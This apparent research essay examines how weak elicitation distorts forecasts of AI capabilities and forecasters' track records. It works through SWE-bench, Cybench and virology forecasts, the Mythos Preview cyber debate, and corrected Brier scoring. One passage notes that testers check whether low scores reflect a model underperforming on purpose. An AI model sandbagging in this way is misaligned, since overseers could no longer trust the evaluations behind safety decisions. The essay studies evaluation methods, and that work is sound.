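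Becker and Lifland particularly wanted experiments on how well different improvements combine. Suppose one technique is worth 5 times the training computation and another 4 times. Together they could be worth 20 times if each keeps its full effect, or little more than 5 times if both correct the same weakness. Becker and Lifland also called for direct measurements on dangerous tasks in place of a general average. Until such data exist, a forecaster can use past gains to set a plausible range, but not to calculate a precise correction.

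### How companies use the results

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and link test results to decisions about a model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies commonly test for these capabilities. Companies can compare a new model with one they already consider safe, test for a specific skill that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, or simulate a large part of an attack. Comparison takes the fewest resources and is often enough for a model clearly weaker than the best ones.

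The report advises testers to use the same prompting techniques on both models and to check whether low scores come from refusals or deliberate underperformance. These steps make the comparison fairer, but they don't solve the problem of small token budgets. AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so two models can look equally capable when tested with a small token budget even though the newer one does much better with a large one.

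A company can respond to a test result even when it falls short of a threshold. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the critical levels in Google's framework, but that its security abilities had risen significantly. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

Repeated testing lets a company measure some of the gains from better elicitation instead of guessing them in advance. Redwood Research recommends repeated testing for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the company can react if a better scaffold makes an old model dangerous. A company that publishes the weights cannot take them back, so it has to estimate future gains before release.

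## What happens when real forecasts are scored against weak and strong test results?

A forecaster who doesn't know how far later testers will raise a model's score can make two predictions, one for a plain test setup and one for the best setup anyone has built. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), which predicted how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks in January 2026. That date has passed, so most of the predictions can now be scored.

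### From a release date to a benchmark score

SWE-bench Verified, the best known of the three benchmarks, has 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and the report and tries to fix the problem, and automated tests check the fix. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises from professional-level competitions. RE-Bench covers machine learning research, and a score of 1 means the agent did as well as human experts.

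Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores in two steps. The first step predicts how much people will like a model's answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see two models' answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess on which a bigger lead in rating means more wins. The ratings of the best models had been rising in a nearly straight line, so for release date t the predicted rating is

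R = c × t + d

They fitted c and d only to models that had the highest rating so far when they came out, because they wanted to predict the best model of the day and not an average one. The second step turns the rating into a benchmark score through an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(aR + b))

The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens near 0% and 100%, so it never predicts a score outside that range. Each extra rating point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. This step used all available models, on the assumption that a model with a given rating gets about the same benchmark score whether or not it is a leading model.

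They chose this method after trying six on past data for 38 models. They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict newer ones. For leading models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points with the two-step method and 12.5 points when they predicted the score directly from the release date. Another method, which replaced the Elo rating with an index built from many benchmark scores, did slightly better at 8.2 points, but too few leading models had all the scores it needed. Some of these predictions reached only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence about a forecast for the following January.

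The forecast needed two versions because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score depended heavily on the scaffold used to test it. Pimpale and colleagues built a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. It allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task, and deleted the oldest messages when the context window filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold, and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

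Even the higher figure was soon exceeded. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists three entries by the software company EPAM that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored 39.6% in October 2024, 55.4% in December and 62.8% at the end of February 2025. Anthropic updated the model under the same name in October 2024, so the first entry may have used older weights, but the rise from December to February came after that update.

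The weak forecast uses only results from the simple scaffold, in which Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models. The strong forecast also uses the best results from public leaderboards. In the terms used earlier, the weak forecast is tied to a specific protocol, while the strong one is a deadline forecast about whatever anyone builds. For January 2026, they predicted a weak score of 54% and a strong score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified (a summary list in the same paper gives 55% and 85%), and 55% and 66% on Cybench. For RE-Bench they made a single forecast of 0.73.

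### The results that stood in January 2026

Scoring the weak forecast requires a plain scaffold that testers applied to every model. The benchmark's maintainers have one called mini-SWE-agent. SWE-bench describes it as a simple loop in which the model gets a problem and a command line, with no other tools. The best result with it at the turn of the year was 74.4%, by Claude Opus 4.5, according to leaderboard data in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

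Several figures could serve as the best public system's score. Yu and colleagues give 78.8%, from an agent called TRAE. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* lists 79.2%, from Sonar's agent with Claude Opus 4.5, in an entry dated December 5, 2025 that is missing from Yu and colleagues' data. Anthropic itself reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The strong forecast drew on public leaderboards, so 79.2% is the closest match. Using 80.9% would change the error by less than two points.

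The evidence for Cybench is thinner. TakeoverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 38% for Claude Opus 4.1 less than two months earlier. *Section 3*, a summary of a document that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives 89% for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Forecast for January 2026 | Predicted | Plain or standard setup | Error | Best result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
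| SWE-bench Verified, weak elicitation | 54% | 74.4% | 20 points too low | 79.2% | 25 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | 87% | 74.4% | 13 points too high | 79.2% | 8 points too high |
| Cybench, weak elicitation | 55% | 55% | none | 89% | 34 points too low |
| Cybench, strong elicitation | 66% | 55% | 11 points too high | 89% | 23 points too low |

On SWE-bench Verified, the strong forecast was closer than the weak one to both results. Its error of 8 points is about what the trials on past data suggested. On Cybench, the weak forecast exactly matched the standard figure of 55%, but this may be a coincidence, because no evidence shows that the 55% came from a scaffold like the one Pimpale and colleagues used. The figure is also Sonnet 4.5's score, and the stronger Opus 4.5 was already available in January.

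The 89% has two problems as evidence against the strong forecast. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 exercises because of technical problems with the rest. If Opus 4.5 had failed all five of the others, its score would have been 78%, still 12 points above the forecast. The document is also from April, which is too late if only results published by January count. It would still count if the rule covers what models released by then could do, since Opus 4.5 came out in November.

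Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that their two Cybench forecasts were unusually close together, and suspected that few people had yet worked hard on that benchmark. Their strong forecast extrapolated from results that reflected this modest effort. The amount of elicitation behind a "best public result" varies, so when more skilled people work on a benchmark, the best result can exceed a trend based on earlier results, when few did.

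The RE-Bench forecast is the hardest to score. It was based on scores supplied by METR, and Pimpale and colleagues did not know in detail which scaffold METR had used. They knew that METR had put little work into elicitation, and said their forecast of 0.73 might be too low for that reason. A tester who ran RE-Bench in January 2026 would not have known which setup to copy, so a result of 0.9, for instance, could have meant that models had improved faster than predicted or that the tester had used a better scaffold.

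Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when agents would solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified. Their best guess was March 2026 with strong elicitation (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) and January 2028 with weak elicitation. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The weak-elicitation forecast was therefore at least 16 months too late, unless much of the score came from memorised answers. OpenAI had raised that problem in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

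### Two scaffolds that are both called simple

The calculation of the weak forecast's 20-point error assumes that mini-SWE-agent is equivalent to the scaffold in the forecast. Mini-SWE-agent has fewer tools, since the model must do everything through the command line, but it has much looser limits on steps and spending. Every model gets up to 250 steps and $3 per problem (SWE-bench, 2025).

In mini-SWE-agent, a run begins with two messages, and each step adds two more, one with the model's command and one with the output. If Pimpale and colleagues counted messages the same way, their cap of 50 messages allowed only 24 steps. In SWE-bench's plot of the share of problems solved against the number of steps, GPT-5's curve flattened only after about 30 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4's kept rising until about 100. A limit of 24 steps would have stopped both models early, and Sonnet 4 would have lost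 more.

The token limit probably mattered less. At every step the model reads the whole conversation again, so the total grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total after n steps is

2,000 × n(n + 1)/2

which comes to 600,000 tokens after 24 steps and about 10 million after 100. A cap of 2 million would then stop the run after 44 steps, well after the message cap had done so.

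For the forecast of 54% to be right, Opus 4.5 would have to lose more than a quarter of its solved problems under the tighter limits. That is possible for a model that works slowly. But the forecast is for the best model in that scaffold, which may not be Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 71.8% in mini-SWE-agent, and if it works in as few steps as GPT-5 did, the cap would have lowered its score less. So 54% was probably too low, though by less than 20 points. Running one or two of the leading models of January 2026 in the original scaffold, whose code is public, would show the actual error.

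A plain scaffold also changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple loop with a command line and file-editing tools, like the one in the forecast. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the computing environment and the token limits, retested important models, and found that their scores rose significantly. It now allows 2 million tokens of new text and another 20 million for rereading earlier text. A limit described only as "2 million tokens" would leave it unclear whether rereading counts.

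A model's settings also affect its score. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a new run of the plain leaderboard, up from 74.4%. The earlier run, in November, used a medium level of reasoning, while the February run used a high level. SWE-bench also warns that results from the first and second versions of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the model now issues commands differently.

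Whether a forecast counts as right can also depend on how strictly the repairs are tested. Yu and colleagues wrote stricter tests for half of the 500 problems and found that many accepted repairs were wrong. Under those tests the best plain result drops from 74.4% to 58%, only four points above the weak forecast. That forecast is still wrong, because it was about the original tests, but a question that said only "can repair 54% of these problems" would leave room for argument about which tests to use.

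### Why the two forecasts were too far apart

The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 33 points apart, but the results were only 5 points apart. The same pattern holds for the odds of success. Moving from the simple scaffold to the best one multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds by 3.4. The forecasts implied that this factor would be 5.7 by January 2026, but for Opus 4.5 it was 1.3.

The leaderboards show this difference across several models. In the table, the plain result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold, and the other plain results come from mini-SWE-agent.

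| Model | Plain scaffold | Best listed system with the same model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62.8% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 76.8% | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 74.4% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.0% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 79.2% | 5 |

The difference has shrunk, at least on this benchmark. Part of the drop after the first row may come from mini-SWE-agent's looser limits. The later rows share one plain scaffold, so something else must explain the fall from 12 points to about 4. Developers may have trained newer models to do this kind of work without help, as METR suspected of GPT-4.

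Time may be another reason. Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and EPAM submitted its 76.8% result in August. The better result for Gemini 3 Pro is dated two days after the model's release. By January, outsiders had had little time to get better results from the newest models, so the last rows may understate what those models can do. The strong forecast would score better at a later date if somebody had by then got 85% with Opus 4.5.

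The strong forecast may have been too high because Pimpale and colleagues combined scores from their own simple scaffold with the best scores from leaderboards. If the older models had mostly weak results and the newer ones mostly strong results, the curve would be too steep, because part of the rise would come from better scaffolds rather than better models. Extending the curve to 2026 would then assume that scaffolds will keep improving as fast as they did in 2024, when EPAM added 16 points in six weeks. Pimpale and colleagues instead warned that both forecasts might be too low, because they had left out the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced with o1.

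### How much did voting add in the MATH contest?

An older forecast missed by much more. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best accuracy anyone would report by June 30, 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best result then was 6.9%, and their central forecast was 12.7%. The actual result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*. It came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM that Lewkowycz and colleagues had fine-tuned on scientific text.

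Minerva scored 50.3% when it wrote many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote on the final answer, and 33.6% when it wrote only one. Sampling and voting therefore added almost 17 points, a little under half of the forecasters' error. Their forecast of 12.7% was poor under either protocol, since it was about 21 points below even the single-solution score.

The fine-tuning made a larger difference. PaLM scored 8.8% without it, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic against that score. But Minerva's extra training used about a tenth as much computation as PaLM's original training, which is a lot to count as elicitation. It is more natural to say that the forecasters failed to foresee both a new model and the voting method used with it. They could hardly have looked up the method, because Wang and colleagues did not publish it for this kind of reasoning until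 March 2022.

The question asked for the best result by any method, so 50.3% was the right number to use. That result, from Minerva, came out on the day the question closed. The same forecasts would have looked far better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

### A virology threshold that a model had already reached

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts in biology and biosecurity estimated when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work. Unlike Steinhardt's forecasters, they did not know the current score. Most expected a model to reach this level only after 2030. Testing with SecureBio, which helped create the test, then indicated that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

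The experts gave their forecasts before those results existed, so two mistakes could explain the error. They may have underestimated how good the models of the day were, or they may have judged those models correctly and underestimated how much better o3 would be. Only a test that brought out the full ability of the models available when they answered could distinguish between the two. If one of those models was already close to the virologists, the experts were wrong mainly because they lacked that measurement.

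The date affected the experts' estimate of epidemic risk as well as their track records. They had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model matched the virologists. By their own reasoning, the 1.5% figure already applied, about five years earlier than most of them had expected.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessors

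A weak test of an old model can also make the next one look like a bigger advance than it is. Write A for a model's attainable capability and g for the elicitation gap in its test, so that the measured score is A − g. The jump that an observer sees between two models is then

(A_new − g_new) − (A_old − g_old) = (A_new − A_old) + (g_old − g_new)

The jump from Pimpale and colleagues' 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonar's 79.2% for Opus 4.5 is 46 points. If the starting point is the stronger 62.2% result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the jump is 17 points. The gap between the two starting points doesn't reflect progress in the models, so a forecaster who takes 46 points as the normal pace will predict too large a jump for the next model.

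This became a practical question in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking. Critics suspected that this skill was exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many security benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding software weaknesses separately from exploiting them.

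For exploitation, Epoch AI merged about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The critics had cited other evidence, including tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Other tests they cited were too easy to show a difference between the two models. On Cybench, for example, both Mythos Preview and its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 solved every exercise that Anthropic ran.

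The seven-month lead depends on how well testers had elicited the models that define the line. If older models had larger elicitation gaps than Mythos Preview, the line is too low and the lead too big. Epoch AI took some precautions. For the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, it used the runs with 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, whose score had levelled off long before 10 million. OpenAI had rebuilt the setup for its own hacking exercises between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI treated the results before and after as separate benchmarks to avoid mistaking improvements in the setup for improvements in the models.

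On the seven-step Cooling Tower, one of these simulated attacks, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 depends on the token budget used to test Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 0.1 steps with 10 million tokens and 1.4 with 100 million, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, so it averaged at least 2.1 steps. Its lead is therefore at least 0.7 steps over the stronger, 100-million-token test of Opus 4.6 and at least 2 over the weaker, 10-million-token test. Both leads could be much larger, because these minimums are calculated as if Mythos Preview completed no steps in the other seven attempts.

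The choice of predecessor also matters. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as a notable jump in its own right. Opus 4.5 scored 89% on Cybench, so comparing Mythos Preview with it instead of Opus 4.6 would count 11 points that Anthropic had already gained two months earlier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

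The jump in exploitation remains despite all this. Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on newer benchmarks that were still hard for both, and Anthropic found that it could often take full control of a program, which earlier models could rarely do. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval puts Mythos Preview three months ahead.

The evidence on finding weaknesses is much less clear. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies to secure their own software. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so there was much more searching than before. Opus 4.6 might have found many of the same weaknesses, but nobody had spent that much on a search with it. The security company AISLE reported that even some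 small open models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had presented as examples.

The software library curl comes closer to a fair comparison, because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. The result is consistent with earlier models being good at this work wherever people had used them thoroughly. But curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world, so even a much better model might have found little because almost nothing was left to find.

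Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding weaknesses probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which faults are serious. How much more it would find than Opus 4.6 for the same money is still unknown. To measure that, testers would have to give Opus 4.6 the same code and budget. A forecaster needs the same kind of test of today's best model before predicting how much the next one will improve.

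## How does weak elicitation distort a forecaster's track record?

People use track records to decide whose predictions to trust. Weak elicitation mainly hurts the records of optimists, because when a test misses an ability the model has, a correct "yes" counts as a mistake. A few wrongly decided outcomes would do little harm to a long record if they hurt optimists and sceptics equally. The calculations below leave out the opposite error, in which a test wrongly indicates that a model has an ability.

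### Yes-or-no predictions

Suppose forecasters answer many questions about whether a model could do some task with a stated amount of effort. Let q be the share of these abilities that are truly attainable, and let m be the probability that the tests miss an attainable one. The share of questions with a recorded outcome of "yes" is then

r = q(1 − m)

A forecaster who always gives the probability p earns a Brier score of (1 − p)² when the recorded outcome is "yes" and p² when it is "no". The expected score is

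r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The second term, r(1 − r), is the same for every forecaster. The first term is zero when p equals r, so the best forecast is the recorded frequency r, not the true frequency q.

The Brier score normally encourages honesty. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls such a score "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the event's true probability. Here, though, the scored event is that a test found the ability, so the score rewards honest forecasts of what testers will find, even if everyone reads it as a measure of how well people understand the models.

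If q = 0.6 and m = 0.3, then r = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A bold forecaster always says 60%, which is right about attainable capability, and a cautious one always says 42%. The bold forecaster's expected score is (0.60 − 0.42)² + 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.276. The table gives the other scores, including that of a forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Score if tests miss 30% | Score if tests miss nothing |
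|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 0.276 | 0.240 |
| Cautious | 42% | 0.244 | 0.272 |
| Knows nothing | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Lower scores are better, so weak testing reverses the ranking of the bold and cautious forecasters and makes the bold one look worse than somebody who knows nothing.

The forecaster whose probability is closer to r has the better expected score. The midpoint between 42% and 60% is 51%, and r falls below that once the tests miss more than 15% of the attainable abilities, so the forecaster who says 42% then does better. A modest miss rate can therefore change the ranking of forecasters whose probabilities are close together. At a miss rate of 30%, a forecaster who says 60% would still beat one who says 5%.

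Whether this is unfair depends on what the forecasters were asked to predict. If they were asked for the release-day result under a named protocol, 42% was the correct forecast, and the bold forecaster deserved the worse score for ignoring how weak the tests would be. The track record is misleading only when people treat those results as evidence of what the model could do under better testing.

### Calibration

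A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 60% likely happen 60% of the time. Suppose someone is perfectly calibrated about attainable capability, and the tests miss 30% of attainable abilities at every level of probability:

| Forecast | Truly attainable | Recorded as "yes" | Apparent error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 63% | 27 |
| 60% | 60% | 42% | 18 |
| 30% | 30% | 21% | 9 |
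| 10% | 10% | 7% | 3 |

This forecaster looks overconfident, most of all about the abilities they were surest the model had. Weak elicitation hardly hurts the score of someone who gives mostly low probabilities. Their average score can even improve, because outcomes that are nearly always "no" are easier to predict. When q is 0.3, the score for a 30% forecast improves from 0.210 under full elicitation to 0.174 when the tests miss 30% of the abilities the model has.

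Weak tests also hide how well a forecaster can tell likely abilities from unlikely ones. *Calibration in Context* (2026) divides the expected score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the frequencies of the outcomes that follow. Discrimination measures how much those frequencies differ between the forecaster's high and low forecasts. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get for always forecasting the overall recorded frequency, r. That score is r(1 − r), as *PredictaBoard* (2025) also explains.

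Suppose the calibrated forecaster says 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. The overall true frequency is again 60%.

| Part of the score | Tests miss nothing | Tests miss 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0405 |
| Discrimination | 0.0900 | 0.0441 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2400 | 0.2436 |
| Brier score | 0.1500 | 0.2400 |

With weak tests, this forecaster barely beats someone who answers 42% to everything and scores 0.2436. But the forecasts are still informative, since abilities rated 90% likely turn up three times as often as those rated 30% likely. Anyone who knew the miss rate could multiply every forecast by 0.7, which would remove the miscalibration and lower the score to 0.1995.

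### How weather forecasters handle missed events

Meteorologists have the same problem with tornadoes, because some go unseen. Pocernich, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, notes that this leaves the official count too low. A correct forecast of an unseen tornado then counts as a false alarm.

Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, shows that ordinary proper scores can then favour people who are worse at forecasting the truth. If the quality of the observations changes over time, the scores can also hide real changes in forecasting skill. Ferro's remedy is to correct the score so that, on average, it equals the score the forecaster would have earned against the truth. If tests can only miss abilities and never invent them, this requirement gives

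corrected score for a recorded "no" = p²

corrected score for a recorded "yes" = [(1 − p)² − m × p²] / (1 − m)

The correction gives a bold forecast extra credit for each recorded "yes", to make up for the times when the forecast was right but the tests missed the ability. With m = 0.3, the bold forecaster scores 0.074 for a "yes" and 0.36 for a "no". When 42% of recorded results are "yes", these scores average 0.240, the same as under full elicitation. The cautious forecaster's corrected average is 0.272, so the correction restores the right order.

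This can matter in practice, as a study of heat forecasts shows. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compared AI weather models with a standard physics-based model, using two datasets of past temperatures. One dataset contains 622,799 cases of record-breaking heat in 2022 and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The AI models were clearly better on one dataset. On the other, the results were mixed, and the physics-based model sometimes had the better Brier score for records. After a correction like Ferro's, the AI models did better on both. They also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations.

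The correction works only if the scorer has a good estimate of the miss rate, m. If the true rate is 30% but the scorer assumes 10%, the cautious forecaster still gets the better score. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* relies on expert opinion or a set of especially reliable "gold standard" observations to estimate such error rates. The equivalent for AI models would be to have a strong team retest a random sample of the abilities that ordinary tests failed to find. Even that would give only a lower bound on m, because the strong team can miss abilities too.

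The miss rate also varies by question. Tests rarely miss an ability that is easy to bring out, but often miss one that needs an elaborate scaffold, so a single correction would give too much credit on some questions and too little on others.

### Numbers and dates

Many forecasts concern a number, such as a time horizon, or the date when that number will pass a threshold. Suppose the attainable time horizon is H₀ at the start and doubles every d months. After t months it is

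H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If weak elicitation always makes the measured value k times too small, testers find H(t)/k. They will not measure a value above a threshold T until the attainable horizon has reached k × T, which takes another log₂(k) doublings. The delay is therefore

delay = d × log₂(k)

The growth rate stays the same, as the logarithm of the measured value shows:

log₂(H(t)/k) = log₂(H₀) − log₂(k) + t/d

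On a chart with a logarithmic scale, weak elicitation lowers the whole line by log₂(k) and leaves its slope at 1/d.

Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If tests find only half of a model's attainable time horizon (k = 2), the delay is 3.6 × log₂(2) = 3.6 months. If a model could first reach a threshold at the start of March, no model would pass it in tests until mid-June. A forecaster who predicted March would look more than three months too early, while one who predicted mid-June would look exactly right. With a doubling time of seven months, the same shortfall would cause a seven-month delay, so weak tests cause shorter delays when models improve faster.

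The delay could also roughly explain a miss rate like 30%. Suppose a question asks whether the best model's time horizon will pass some threshold by December 31. A test that lags by 3.6 months wrongly resolves the question as "no" only if the attainable horizon passed the threshold in the last 3.6 months before the deadline. If the crossing dates for questions whose true answer is "yes" are spread evenly over the year, the tests will miss 3.6/12, or 30%, of those questions. The misses fall on the close questions, which do the most to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

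### Is the shortfall really constant?

If weak elicitation understated capability by a constant factor, forecasts of growth rates could still be scored fairly, even though forecasts of levels could not. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found this pattern for a different source of error, the uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 would still move the date a threshold is reached by 4.3 months.

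However, ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task difficulty, which could change the measured doubling time. Token caps can cause such errors, and the time horizons AISI measured grew about 60% faster with its larger token budget. If the true doubling time were 3.6 months and the same ratio held, capped tests would give a doubling time of about 5.8 months, and a forecaster who had predicted the true rate would look far too optimistic.

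The shortfall could also shrink over time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a poor scaffold reduced every model's ability by the same small amount, it could cut the measured horizon several-fold for a model in the 2-to-30-minute range, but by much less for a stronger one. As models moved beyond that range, k would fall, and measured progress would be faster than real progress.

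The measured pace of progress can change even without a new model. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. METR then added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the pace rose considerably. METR had changed the tasks, not the elicitation, but the revision would still have improved the record of anyone who had predicted faster growth.

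A twofold shortfall is also hard to notice in any single measurement. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Earlier intervals had typically extended by a factor of about two in each direction. These intervals reflect chance in which tasks were included, not how much better the model would have done with a better scaffold. Averaging many measurements reduces the error from task selection, but not the error from a scaffold that is too weak for every model, because that lowers every measurement.

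### Low last points

People have had more time to find good prompts and scaffolds for older models. If a chart shows the best result so far for every model, its newest points are the most likely to rise later. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming each new model doubles the attainable time horizon.

| Model | Attainable time horizon | Shortfall today (k) | Best result so far | Growth over the previous model |
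|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 1 hour | 1 | 1 hour | |
| B | 2 hours | 1 | 2 hours | 2 times |
| C | 4 hours | 1.25 | 3.2 hours | 1.6 times |
| D | 8 hours | 1.6 | 5 hours | 1.6 times |
| E (newest) | 16 hours | 2 | 8 hours | 1.6 times |

Progress seems to slow after model B, although the models are improving as fast as before. If they came out 3.6 months apart, the doubling time would seem to rise from 3.6 months to 5.3. A year later, when people have worked on C, D and E for longer, the apparent slowdown at those models will have mostly disappeared, and there will be another one among newer models.

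This happens only when the chart mixes old models' later results with new models' early ones, as a leaderboard of best systems does. If the chart used each model's release-day score and k had always been 2, every point would be too low by the same factor and the slope would be right. METR's time horizons are closer to this case, because METR normally measures each new model in one short round of testing.

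Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, so there is no general slowdown for late elicitation to explain. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics. The acceleration could look smaller than it was if some capabilities were elicited only after release, or larger if developers have become better at eliciting them before release.

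### One weak test can settle many predictions

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% or 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold. Predictions that the model would reach 40%, 50% and 60% would all be wrong if scored against the weaker result and right if scored against the stronger one. The choice of scaffold decides all three, even though they appear as separate entries in a track record.

This makes it much harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If every prediction had its own independent test, it would take about 120 predictions for the expected difference between the bold and cautious forecasters to reach twice its standard error. Suppose instead that they make 100 predictions, 25 on each of four models. Each model has a 50% chance of getting a thorough test that misses nothing and a 50% chance of getting a weak one that misses 60% of the model's attainable abilities. The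 average miss rate is still 30%, but a model's recorded frequency of "yes" is now either 60% or 24%.

Statisticians convert such a record into an equivalent number of independent predictions. With n predictions in total, b on each model, and a correlation of ρ between outcomes for the same model, the number is

n / [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the quality of the test. Both possible frequencies are 18 points away from the average of 42%, so

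ρ = 0.18² / (0.42 × 0.58) = 0.133

The 100 predictions therefore provide only as much information as 100 / (1 + 24 × 0.133), or about 24, independent ones. A thousand predictions about the same four models would be equivalent to about 29. Predictions about more models, tested by different teams, would add much more information.

With so few tests, luck can decide who looks better. If all four tests are thorough, the bold forecaster has the better expected score. If one is weak, the two forecasters tie. If two or more are weak, which has a probability of 11/16, the cautious forecaster leads. Adding models reduces the role of luck, but it also makes the wrong ranking more likely as long as tests miss 30% of attainable abilities on average.

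Errors shared across models distort predictions that compare models less than predictions about a single model. METR points out that different models' results are correlated, so a comparison is somewhat less uncertain than each model's time horizon. If a faulty task or a small budget halves both models' time horizons, the ratio between them stays the same. But the errors cancel only if they shrink both time horizons by the same proportion, and scaffolds often suit one model better than another.

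### Learning from a distorted record

If the bold forecaster sees that only 42% of their 60% predictions came true, they might reasonably say 42% next time. This will improve their score as long as the tests stay equally weak. Once testers start using better scaffolds and larger budgets, r rises towards 60%. If it reaches 60%, the forecaster's expected score is 0.272, which is worse than the 0.240 they would have expected had they kept saying 60%.

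Forecasting platforms and employers can repeat the mistake when they give more weight to people with better records. A plain average of the two forecasts is 51%. If a platform uses only the better scorer's forecast, it reports 42% and ignores the forecast from the person who was right about the models.

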